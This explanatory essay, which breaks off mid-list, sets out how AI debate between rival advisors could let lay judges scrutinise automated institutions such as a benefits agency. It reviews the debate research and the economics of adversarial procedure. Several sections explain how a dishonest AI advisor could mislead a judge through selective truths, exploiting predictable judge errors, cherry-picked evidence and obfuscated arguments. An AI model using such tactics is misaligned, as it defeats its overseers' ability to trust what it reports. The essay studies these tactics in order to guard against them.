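# Competing AI advisors as a way for the public to understand automated institutions

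## What is being proposed?

Debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which is right. Researchers devised it for training AI. Under a newer proposal, rival AI systems would argue about how an institution reached its decisions, and citizens, legislators or courts would judge between them.

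Automated institutions are agencies, courts, companies or markets in which software or AI makes most of the decisions. It is hard to say how many there are. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and marked 445 as high-impact, according to Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law article on AI in government. The inventory shows how widely AI has spread in these agencies, but not what share of decisions it makes.

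People lose the ability to follow such an institution for several reasons. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes complexity from secrecy, since even experts cannot understand some statistical models, while trade-secret law hides others. Volume is another obstacle, because agencies make millions of individual determinations a year and, as Caputo notes, most never get any outside review. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, add that an agency which replaces its staff with software gradually loses the people who could have done the work. Because few people had yet dealt with such services directly, their survey experiment had British respondents read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services run by people or by AI. Descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government but lowered respondents' sense of control.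 Both fell sharply when the description stressed that nobody could assess, reverse or challenge the system.

Some issues were too complex for overseers long before AI. When the US Supreme Court deliberated over *Chevron*, a technical 1984 case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Rival AI advisors are meant to give a confused judge a better option than deferring to the agency.

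### One cut payment

Suppose a benefits agency pays a monthly allowance to people in low-income households. Each month its system compares every claimant's file with the tax records and recalculates the payment, and no official looks at the result. One month the system cuts a claimant's payment by a third. She receives a letter with the new amount and the phrase "change in household income". Her own income has not changed. The disputed claim is that the system followed the law when it cut her payment.

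The case is invented, but it resembles real ones. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of public disputes over AI systems, includes fights over home care in Arkansas, childcare benefits in the Netherlands and cash assistance in Jordan. Each lasted at least seven years.

In a debate, two AI advisors would each argue an assigned side, one that the agency's system followed the law and the other that it did not. They would address a lay judge, a person with no expertise in the matter, who might be a citizen on a panel or a judge in an ordinary court. Suppose the advisor arguing against the agency says that the system counted a lodger's wages as household income, which the statute forbids. The agency's advisor replies that the system skips anyone whom the file records as a lodger. The opposing advisor answers that this field is blank in the claimant's file, and that the system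 treats a person with a blank field as a family member. The judge now needs to check only that field and how the system handles a blank, rather than understand the whole system.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears and may question a single advisor that argues its assigned side, right or wrong. The comparison isolates what an opponent adds. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two formats with people who judged factual claims about COVID-19. A consultant assigned to defend the cut could truthfully say that the program skips recorded lodgers and not mention the blank field, which the judge would have to think of herself. A claimant who asks the agency's own chatbot why her money has gone down is in much the same position.

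Lawyers also distinguish adversarial from inquisitorial procedures by who gathers the evidence. In an adversarial procedure, the opposing parties gather it. The claimant's side would look for the blank field, the agency's side would collect whatever supports the cut, and the court would rule on what the two had brought. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge, or an expert the judge appoints, would obtain the file and the program and investigate. *Speech Contestation by Design* (Elkin-Koren and Perel, 2023) describes the adversarial form as a basic element of common-law systems, based on the assumption that setting out the contesting positions is the best way to test factual evidence. Experiments can check this assumption about human judges.

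The two pairs of terms are easy to confuse because a debate looks like a trial. But a debate can use evidence that a neutral expert collected, and in AI experiments the researchers often give both sides the same material. In the benefits case, the agency owns the file, the code and the logs. Disclosure, which means handing over the records that the other side needs to test a claim, therefore has to come first. Without it, the advisor arguing against the agency could only guess about the lodger.

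### Where the idea comes from

The debate game comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI. They wanted to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to grade, so they proposed having a second system find faults in the first one's answers. Both agents receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training reinforces the behavior that wins.

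Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the winning strategy and well-trained agents should end up honest. In theory, with an idealised judge and perfect play, debate can then settle questions far beyond what the judge could check alone. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question. Their own evidence was slight. In their experiment, two programs argued over which digit a hidden handwritten image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a third program that acted as judge. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when the debaters chose them. The experiment had no human judge, and for debates in ordinary language the method was, in their words, "proposal only".

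Irving and colleagues found legal argument a useful analogy, since experts in court explain details to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. They thought that knowing when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing AI debates. They also pointed out an important difference for the benefits case. In their game the agents choose what to argue and may even agree, so neither has to lie. An advisor with an assigned side must defend that side, and if the cut was unlawful, the advisor defending it can win only by misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues did assign one agent to lie in their digit experiment, but they did so as a hard test of whether the honest agent would still win, whereas the public version of debate would make assigned sides the normal arrangement.

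*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) already described the 2018 debate scheme as a way to safely get advice from highly capable AI. But debate's main purpose has remained supervising training, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) still introduces it that way.

Niva Elkin-Koren, a law professor, proposed rival AI systems to address a different problem, the automatic removal of posts by online platforms. A platform's filter is typically designed for a single goal, such as blocking hate speech, and neglects others, such as fair use or free expression. In *Contesting Algorithms*, a 2019 Berkman Klein Center talk, Elkin-Koren argued that traditional legal rights and procedures are poorly equipped for opaque, constantly changing filters. *Contesting algorithms* (Elkin-Koren, 2020) proposes an adversarial remedy in which a public AI system, built around the neglected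 values, checks the platform's system.

Elkin-Koren and Perel later described how this would work. Before a platform removes a post, the public system checks it against norms from independent bodies such as civil society organisations or the courts. If the two systems reach the same decision, the platform removes the post. If their decisions differ, the removal waits until the systems' scores or a human reviewer settle the conflict, and both systems then learn from the result. As an example of what goes wrong today, Elkin-Koren and Perel cite Manny Marotta, a history graduate who ran an account reporting the news of a century earlier. In 2021 Instagram removed his post on Hitler's election as party leader in 1921, then rejected his appeal. A court would have had to explain publicly how it weighed the post's historical value against the danger of incitement.

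If this were applied to the benefits agency, an independent body would run its own system over every proposed cut, and the claimant would keep her full payment while the two systems disagreed. Unlike the 2018 game, this would check decisions before they did harm and would reach people who would never have appealed. But the two systems only compare results and do not argue, and a lay judge may never be involved. Elkin-Koren and Perel also aim mainly to bring conflicts of values into the open, whereas the claimant wants to know whether the agency broke a rule.

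*Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) is a philosophical paper on whether language models could replace human experts as advisors to elected assemblies. Špecián imagines an assembly of several hundred lay members who consult the models, deliberate among themselves and then vote. Špecián worries less about invented facts, which deliberation may catch, than about an advisor that lets its own values influence the decision by giving correct but selective facts. Špecián suggests debate between models, an idea taken from Irving and colleagues, as one safeguard, but doubts that it goes far enough, because advice also involves choosing what to stress and how to frame it. The paper therefore adds dissenting opinions, in which models set out each position's weaknesses, assumptions and trade-offs. It reports no trials of these proposals and calls for experiments.

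*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) reviews a wider literature on "contestable AI". That literature also discusses adversarial debate, but between the people who live under a system and the people who design and run it.

No agency or court appears to operate a scheme in which rival AI advisors argue before lay judges about an automated decision. Caputo favours using AI to audit the government's AI decisions, but treats even such audits as a speculative possibility. The closest working system is probably *AI-Voyager* (2026), a research system that helps residents read, question and redraft the rules that govern AI, drawing on 3,653 official documents. It does not have advisors argue against each other. In a study of 24 people who used it, the citations attached to its answers rarely led anyone to check the source.

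### From a training signal to a public verdict

Using debate in a benefits agency rather than in the laboratory changes the purpose of a verdict. In training, a verdict is one signal among many. Suppose that one advisor in each debate is honest and the other is not, that the winner scores 1 and the loser −1, and that the judge picks the honest one with the same probability *p* in every case. The honest advisor then scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which is 0.8 if the judge is right nine times in ten and still 0.2 if the judge is right six times in ten. In both cases training pushes towards honesty, and wrong verdicts only slow it down.

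Training advisors by having them debate before a judge works only if the judge's mistakes are random. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors to average out during training, but they worry about systematic ones. Judges make these errors predictably, so an advisor can steer a dispute towards them. If judges always believed a statement that cited an official form number, training would produce advisors that cite form numbers. Even without such errors, the safety argument of Buhl and colleagues covers only low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage.

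Random error is fairly harmless in training, but in a case like the claimant's it is an injustice to somebody. If a thousand people in her position go before a judge who is right nine times in ten, about a hundred get the wrong verdict, and the correct verdicts in the other cases don't help them. Appeals would catch some of these errors, but an appeal also ends in a single verdict, and many people never bring one.

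Irving and colleagues expected software that imitates human judges to decide most of the debates during training, and the trained agents can then give their answers without debating. Neither shortcut makes sense for a public institution, where the purpose of the debate is for citizens to hear the argument. A model that predicts what they would have decided leaves them knowing no more than before.

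Using AI debate to help the public understand an institution requires people to learn why it made a decision, which using debate for training does not. Abiri argues that even a perfectly accurate decision can look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why the system made it. In a debate, the advisors choose which reasons to give. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different sets of true statements can lead to the same correct verdict, so the advisors are free to shape what else the judge learns. For example, a claimant might win because her file had a blank field, but people would find out that the program treats every blank in the country the same way only if an advisor had a motive to mention it.

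The evidence therefore has to show whether lay judges who hear rival advisors reach the right verdict, and whether they do so more often than they would with a single advisor. It also has to show whether, when the verdict is right, the judge and the wider public know more about how the institution works than they did before.

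## Why might two biased advisors reveal more than one neutral one?

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how a decision-maker who knows little can learn from better-informed people who want to sway the decision. Much of their work on trials starts from the model in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986). In this model, the parties hold evidence that the judge can verify once they produce it. They can withhold any of it, but they cannot forge evidence.

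A single party can mislead within those rules. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) gives the example of a seller who truthfully reports that a product meets one standard but not that it fails a stricter one. The consultant defending the benefit cut misled in the same way.

A shrewd judge can protect herself by treating an advisor's silence as a bad sign. Suppose she thinks the claimant's file is equally likely to support the cut or refute it. The agency's advisor obtains the file eight times in ten and shows it whenever it supports the cut. If the advisor shows nothing, either it has no file or it is hiding one that refutes the cut, and by Bayes' rule the chance that the cut was lawful is one in six. If the judge were certain that the advisor had the file, she could conclude from its silence that the file refutes the cut. But this defence works only if the judge considers why the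 advisor is silent and has a fair idea of what it knows, and many lay judges would meet neither condition.

Milgrom and Roberts found that if the advisors' interests are sufficiently opposed, even an unsophisticated judge who ignores their motives reaches the decision she would have reached with full information. If both advisors know all the evidence, and what they have shown so far would lead to a wrong verdict, one of them would be better off with the right verdict and can bring it about by showing the rest. The judge would have to trust a single neutral advisor to present the evidence for both sides, but she only has to trust each of two rivals to present the evidence that helps its own side.

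### When false statements cost little

That result depends on evidence that nobody can forge. Crawford and Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), analysed the opposite case, known as cheap talk, in which the informed party can send any message without penalty and the listener cannot check it. The listener still learns something if the two want nearly the same thing. As their interests diverge, the messages become vaguer, and beyond a certain point the listener does best to ignore them. An advisor with an assigned side is past that point, because it wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. The agency's advisor would call every cut lawful and the claimant's advisor would call every cut unlawful, so a judge with only these statements would learn nothing. Vaccari (2023) accordingly limits the favourable result to well-informed senders who would lose more by misreporting than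 they could gain.

An advisor in an AI debate could make many of its claims just as easily if they were false. For example, it can write that a field in a file is blank when the field is full. That statement becomes evidence only if the judge can open the file and look, which is why debate is meant to narrow a dispute to a point she can check.

Distorting the facts in court often costs money, and *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) assumes that greater distortions cost more, as when expert witnesses charge more to stretch the truth further. The arbiter in the model knows these costs, expects the exaggeration and corrects for it, so the award is right but the money spent on distortion is wasted. In an earlier article, *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet found that each party distorts less when both testify than when it testifies alone.

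Under the adversarial procedure, however, the parties in this model choose whether to testify, and they never both do. One comes forward only if the truth is far enough from what the arbiter already expects. In the simplest version, which allows no exaggeration, suppose that the arbiter expects an underpayment of $100 and that testifying costs $10. The claimant testifies if the true figure is at least $110, the agency testifies if it is at most $90, and neither testifies if it is in between. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the arbiter decides in advance how many parties to hear. Emons and Fluet find that this works better when accuracy matters very little or a great deal, and that the adversarial procedure works better in between. If distortion is expensive and testifying is cheap, the inquisitorial procedure works better however much accuracy matters, because the arbiter can insist on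 hearing both sides. AI advisors would make testimony cheap, but they would probably make distortion cheap too, and a lay judge would not know how much distortion to correct for.

### Who looks harder?

In the cases so far, the parties already had the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would find it. They compared one investigator who looks into both sides with two advocates who look into one side each. Their employer can reward them based only on the final decision, not on their effort. Evidence on one side changes the decision, but evidence on both sides cancels out, leaving the decision the same as if nobody had looked.

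Suppose a search for evidence on either side succeeds four times in ten. An investigator who is paid when the decision moves has a 0.4 chance of being paid if she searches one side only. Searching the other side as well raises this to 0.48, the chance that exactly one of the two searches succeeds, so the second search is worth only 0.08 of the fee. An advocate who is paid when her own side wins raises her chance of being paid from zero to 0.24 by searching, since she finds something with probability 0.4 and her opponent finds nothing with probability 0.6. The same fee therefore gives her three times as much incentive to search as it gives the investigator to make the second search. If searches succeed more than half the time, the second search lowers the investigator's chance of being paid, and no fee of this kind will get her to make it.

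*Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones even when the employer can pay them according to the information they provide. AI advisors don't collect fees, so the argument applies to them only as far as their training rewards them in a similar way. A developer who can reward an AI investigator only for its verdict has the same difficulty as Dewatripont and Tirole's employer.

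Other models give the opposite answer. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (2017), one expert's search reduces the other's motive to search, and a judge may prefer one biased expert to two opposed ones. Lefebvre and Martimort (2026), in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, attribute a similar effect to how silence is interpreted. In the example above, when the agency's advisor showed nothing, the judge thought the cut was probably unlawful, so the advisor had a strong reason to get the file. That reason weakens if the claimant also has an advisor that is equally likely to have the file and hides it whenever it supports the cut. When both advisors show nothing, the judge has equal reason to suspect each and stays at even odds, so neither loses much by not having looked for the file.

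The models disagree partly because their advisors look for different things. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates each look for evidence for their own side, while the rival lobbyists in Lefebvre and Martimort's comparison investigate the same fact. Two advisors that only check whether the same field is blank may well be less diligent than one advisor that is solely responsible for checking it.

### The burden of proof

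*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) models a neutral arbitrator who can investigate and is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. The adversarial procedure still does strictly better because the arbitrator can decide who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if nobody proves anything.

Suppose the agency's advisor can prove the truth in nine cases out of ten when it wants to, and the claimant's advisor in one out of ten. A judge who investigates for herself can prove it in five out of ten, the average of the two. Suppose also that half of all cuts are lawful. If the judge investigates alone, she has to guess in half of all cases, so she decides 25 per cent of all cases wrongly. If she instead hears the advisors and rules against the agency whenever neither proves its case, she errs only when the cut was lawful and the agency's advisor could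 not prove it, which happens in 5 per cent of cases. If she puts the burden of proof on the claimant, she gets 45 per cent wrong.

The gain in this example arises only because one advisor is better informed than the other and the judge knows which. Shin's working paper attributes the gain to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, while the arbitrator's own information has no such effect.

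*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) qualifies Shin's argument. Producing evidence can be expensive, because someone has to sort and redact the documents, and disclosing them may give away trade secrets. An advisor will therefore disclose only evidence that is good enough to justify the expense. An advisor that is undecided about whether to disclose knows that its case is better than the judge would infer from its silence. If an opponent is also going to produce evidence, the advisor expects that evidence to move the judge closer to the truth anyway, so it stays silent and avoids the expense. Adding an opponent can therefore reduce disclosure, and Kartik and colleagues construct cases in which the judge ends up worse off than with one advisor.

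Penalties for concealment reverse the effect. An advisor undecided about whether to disclose then has a worse case than its silence suggests. The opponent's evidence is likely to reveal this, so the advisor discloses more, and adding another advisor always helps the judge. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million that US regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. For an automated agency, the argument for rival advisors is therefore much stronger if the law makes hiding a log more burdensome than handing it over.

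### How a court combines what it hears

Even if both sides search and neither forges anything, the court can combine their evidence badly. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare an adversarial court, which relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, with an inquisitorial court, which takes the average of a neutral sample. They find that neither is always better.

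Suppose the dispute is about how often the agency's program classifies lodgers correctly. Different batches of old files give success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true average is 0.5. Each advisor draws batches at random and shows the court only the one that suits it best. The court then takes the midpoint of the two rates. The highest of *n* draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), and the lowest averages 1/(*n* + 1). If each advisor makes 9 draws, the court sees an average of 0.9 from the agency and 0.1 from the claimant, and the midpoint averages 0.5.

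The adversarial court is slightly more precise here. Its midpoint has a standard deviation of 0.064, compared with 0.068 for a neutral expert who averages all 18 draws. This advantage depends on the draws being spread evenly between fixed limits, which makes the extreme draws unusually informative.

If the agency's advisor instead makes 99 draws and the claimant's advisor makes 4, the expected extremes are 0.99 and 0.2, and the midpoint is 0.595. The court would then overrate the program by almost a fifth, although every figure it saw was genuine. A neutral expert's average would still centre on 0.5. The court could correct its estimate if it knew how many batches each side had examined, but it would have to require the advisors to disclose this, because the agency's advisor has no reason to mention the 98 results it left out.

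A judge's prior belief about the agency may also distort the result. Botelho describes a model by Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) in which a naive jury biased towards one side still estimates the truth accurately from the evidence that the parties select. Farmer and Pecorino (2000) changed the model so that the bias multiplies the evidence instead of adding to it, and found that adversarial presentation could make the bias worse. Theory alone doesn't show which form of bias fits real jurors.

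Sometimes everyone has all the evidence and the dispute is about what it means. *Adversarial decision-making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that chooses between two sides' interpretations by picking the one that seems to fit the evidence better. If the court never misjudges the fit, any exaggerated interpretation loses to a slightly more moderate one, so both sides end up proposing the best interpretation available. Exaggeration becomes worth the risk when the court makes mistakes.

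In their model, a side wins with probability *L*<sub>1</sub><sup>λ</sup>/(*L*<sub>1</sub><sup>λ</sup> + *L*<sub>2</sub><sup>λ</sup>), where *L*<sub>1</sub> is the likelihood of its interpretation, *L*<sub>2</sub> is the likelihood of its opponent's, and λ measures how well the court can tell the two apart. An interpretation with twice the likelihood of its rival wins half the time if λ is 0, two thirds of the time if λ is 1 and 94 per cent of the time if λ is 4. Decisions by an error-prone court lean towards the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This lean disappears as the court gets better at comparing the two or as evidence accumulates. Rival advisors could therefore help a judge who compares interpretations well, but push one who compares them poorly towards whichever advisor exaggerates more. Researchers have tested some of these theories on people in laboratory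 experiments on trials.

### Cross-examination

Advisors can also attack each other's evidence. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", and a later critic, John Langbein, called that praise an article of faith. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026, *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*) works out when cross-examination helps.

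In the model, a plaintiff has to prove a case against a defendant. There may be one piece of evidence or two. The first is only suggestive, but the second, if it exists, is conclusive. A plaintiff who finds both may show only the first. The defendant can then question the plaintiff to suggest that evidence is missing. Questioning can't prove this, but plaintiffs who are hiding evidence fail it more often than honest ones do.

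The defendant wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible, and so picks the harshest questioning that the court will still take seriously. Many honest plaintiffs fail as well. For any given amount of evidence gathered, the court makes as many mistakes as before, but more of them favour the defendant. The plaintiff then searches less because evidence is less likely to win the case, and the defendant searches less because questioning is a substitute for finding counterevidence. The court ends up less informed than if it had allowed no questions.

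Re-examination corrects much of this. The plaintiff's own lawyer can ask the follow-up question that the cross-examiner avoided, and a cross-examiner who expects this chooses a fairer line of questioning in the first place. Fluet and Lanzi calculated an example, with these results in per cent:

| | No examination | Cross-examination only | Cross- and re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 85.6 | 79.4 | 84.4 |
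| Defendant finds the evidence | 50.3 | 30.8 | 41.2 |
| Honest plaintiff fails questioning | – | 44.0 | 4.8 |
| Concealing plaintiff fails questioning | – | 84.9 | 54.5 |
| Court decides correctly | 76.8 | 73.7 | 77.4 |

A court with direct access to the evidence would be right 85 per cent of the time, so even the best of these procedures falls well short. The improvement from re-examination is also small and not guaranteed. When Fluet and Lanzi assumed questions that more easily make an honest person look dishonest, the court was right 71.7 per cent of the time with cross-examination alone and 76.0 per cent with re-examination added, still less often than with no examination. They conclude that a procedure should have either no examination or cross-examination with a safeguard. The judge can replace re-examination with her own questions if she can ask the same ones. In an AI debate, this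 would mean that neither advisor should have the last word when accusing the other of hiding something.

### Does the benefits agency meet the conditions?

Two advisors assigned to opposite sides have conflicting interests only over the verdict. If the dispute is over one woman's payment, the agency may prefer to concede quietly, which ends the argument before anyone mentions other files. If the dispute were over the broader question of whether the program handles blank fields lawfully, those files would matter to the verdict.

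The agency holds all the records, so the condition that nobody can forge evidence is met only if someone outside the agency can confirm them. Even without forging anything, an agency that has updated its program since the cut could hand over genuine code other than the version that made the decision. An independent body could hold dated copies of the software and records, with penalties for altering them. The advisors' own summaries of this material would remain cheap talk until the judge, or someone she trusts, checked them.

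The agency is furthest from meeting the condition that both sides are informed, since the claimant's advisor depends entirely on what the agency discloses. Shin's result suggests putting the burden of proof on the agency, and the model of Kartik and colleagues suggests penalising concealment. Neither measure helps if the agency no longer understands its own system. The models assume that somebody has the relevant fact or can find it, but in such an agency both sides may search and fail.

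The two sides are also unlikely to have equal resources. In *Expert Asymmetry*, Granato, Callister and Pang (2026) describe how defendants in securities cases have an advantage in experts. They expect the same in all class actions, and see it as a reason for courts to appoint more of their own experts. The agency's advisor could run the program on millions of old files and pick the batch that best supports its case, while the claimant's advisor might see only hers. Public money could buy the claimant an equally capable advisor, but it would still have few results to choose from unless the agency let it search the same files.

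## How could a lay judge settle a dispute too large to follow?

Even if both advisors can search the same files, the judge cannot read a million of them or follow every operation in a program. In recursive debate, the advisors narrow the dispute until it is small enough for her to check.

### Halving the disagreement

Suppose both advisors accept the claimant's file and a written version of the payment rules, but the agency's advisor says the resulting payment is $400 and the claimant's advisor says it is $600. Working out the payment takes 1,048,576 steps, each a single operation such as adding two numbers or comparing two entries. At one step a second, the judge would need about twelve days without a break to check them all.

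So that the judge doesn't have to check all 1,048,576 steps, the agency's advisor states every figure that the program holds in memory at the halfway point, after step 524,288. If the claimant's advisor accepts these figures, the two advisors first differ somewhere in the second half, and if it rejects them, they first differ in the first half. They then repeat the process on that half. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, leaving 1,024 after ten rounds and one after twenty. The advisors agree on the figures before that step and disagree on the figures after it. It might be the step at which the agency's advisor adds a lodger's wages to the household income. The judge looks up the rule for that step, and her answer decides the case.

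An honest advisor that can redo the calculation always wins this game, provided the judge checks the last remaining step correctly. A wrong result must come from a wrong step. If the dishonest advisor gives false figures for the midpoint, there is a mistake in the first half; otherwise, there is one in the second. The honest advisor can tell which half and steer the dispute there.

Irving and colleagues applied the same method to counting, for example counting the prime numbers below some huge number. It would also work for a claim about a whole country, such as that the agency's program misread 30,000 of 1,048,576 files. If the advisors disagree about the total, they must disagree about the count in at least one half of the files. After twenty rounds of halving, they disagree about a single file, which the judge can read.

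Software can referee disputes in the same way. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a protocol in which a referee guides two parties to the first step they dispute, then runs that step itself. The parties compare short fingerprints of the program's memory, so nobody has to read the memory in full. *opML* (2024) applies the idea to disputed results from machine-learning models. We can't tell from either paper how well a lay judge would do, because a software referee only has to run the disputed step, not understand it.

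Halving tests whether a result follows from the file, but not whether the file is right. If the file wrongly lists the lodger as a relative, both advisors will arrive at $400 and have no dispute to halve. Halving also works only if the calculation gives the same result every time. Irving and colleagues point out that if the steps involve chance, a dishonest advisor can choose outcomes that look plausible one at a time but are extremely unlikely together. An agency could avoid this by logging the random numbers its system used.

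### What a judge could settle in theory

To find the limits of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program alone can answer only questions that are fairly easy to work out. If one advisor proposes an answer, the program can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku. With two advisors taking turns, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

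The extra power comes from the replies. If each advisor makes one statement about a question *q*, the first can win when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is some statement *x* for which the judge *H* says yes whatever the reply *y*. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and debates whose number of turns can grow with the question reach all of PSPACE. One such question is who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. Nobody could examine every possible game, but an amateur can watch two perfect players play one and count the score.

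This result assumes optimal play, meaning that the advisors always find the best statement, even if finding it takes more computing power than anyone has. It also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and a question precise enough for a program to judge. Irving and colleagues therefore offer it as an analogy rather than a forecast.

A human judge would also have to accept that one flaw is enough to lose. Halving discards every step except the last, but a person may stay loyal to an advisor that made a moving point earlier. She may not understand the words in the step she is checking, either. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which the dispute comes down to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. She could still check whether the conclusion follows from the statements both sides accept, but they expected this example to leave readers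 uneasy and left the question to experiments.

### Less work for the honest advisor

An honest advisor could lose because the winning reply takes too long to compute. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that keep the work manageable for both the honest advisor and the judge. For a calculation of *T* steps, the honest advisor's work grows roughly as *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For the payment above, *T* log<sub>2</sub> *T* is about 21 million, which is very little for a computer. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the calculation.

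In one version, an advisor writes out the entire calculation and its opponent points to a line it says is wrong. The judge checks only that line.

Some steps need human judgement, and people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing whether caffeine helps students learn, where badly designed studies have to be left out. The advisor states how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in a given study, say three in four. If the opponent objects, a group of people look at the study, and the advisor wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw. The method requires that small errors in these estimates cannot add up to change the conclusion. The more sensitive the conclusion is to such errors, the more human judgements the method needs.

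Advisors could use the same method to predict whether most people would call somebody a lodger. But a court has to decide what the word means in the statute, which a poll cannot settle.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. They treat the disputed calculation as a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two bits (zeros or ones) into one. One advisor lists the output of every gate, and the other gives the position of a gate whose output it says is wrong. The judge reads that position, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates, she reads at most log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3 bits. With 1,048,576 gates, that is 20 bits for the position and 3 for the gate's output and inputs, or 23 in all.

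They also proved that, for any question an efficient debate can settle, the amount the judge has to read need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length roughly doubles the reading. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits in any form of debate.

These results again assume all-powerful advisors, and they measure only how much the judge reads. A judge could read 23 bits and reach the right verdict while knowing nothing about the agency except what one gate does.

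### When neither advisor can find the mistake

The 2023 method works only if an advisor can write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. An obvious way around this is to let the advisor break its claim into smaller claims, and so on, but spell out only the disputed branch. This could save a huge number of checks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that if each claim breaks into *q* smaller ones over *d* levels, checking everything at the bottom takes *q*<sup>*d*</sup> checks. If each claim breaks into ten over six levels, that is a million checks.

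In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this approach that they found by running debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one containing an error that neither debater can find.

Prime numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose a dishonest advisor claims that 91 is prime, meaning that only 1 and 91 divide it. If that were true, dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 64. This test proves that 91 has other divisors without finding them. The dishonest advisor then splits its claim in two, saying that no number from 2 to 5 divides 91 and that no number from 6 to 90 does. Anyone can reject the second claim by finding 7 or 13. But for some numbers more than 600 digits long, a computer can run such a test quickly, while nobody has a practical way to find the divisors. The honest advisor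 then knows that one of the two claims is false but has to guess which. Whichever range it picks, the dishonest advisor can split that range again.

When a critic says that an argument contains a mistake but cannot find it, the judge cannot safely accept or reject the argument. The critic may be right, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, honest argument. Checking steps at random seldom helps. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks fifty has a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

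Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might see through the prime-number trick because the argument looks so odd. Their physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, for every physics question they studied, debaters could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones. An expert's long experience may justify being 90 per cent sure of an answer, yet the expert may be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

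Something similar could happen with an automated agency. Suppose its advisor claims that a fraud-scoring model never gives different scores to two households that differ only in nationality. The advisor splits this claim into claims about households with and without children, then splits those by region and income. The opposing advisor may have good statistical reasons to think that some of these pairs do get different scores. But if such pairs are rare, it may have no practical way to find one.

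Barnes and Christiano found remedies for some other tricks. For example, to stop a debater from changing the meaning of a word halfway through, the opponent can question a saved copy of that debater that has no access to the later argument. But they found no remedy for obfuscation, and concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. When the advisors have limited computing power, debate can therefore settle a much smaller class of problems than PSPACE.

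### Prover and estimator

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One advisor, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
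2. The prover breaks the claim into a few smaller claims that together decide it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one of them and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The two repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

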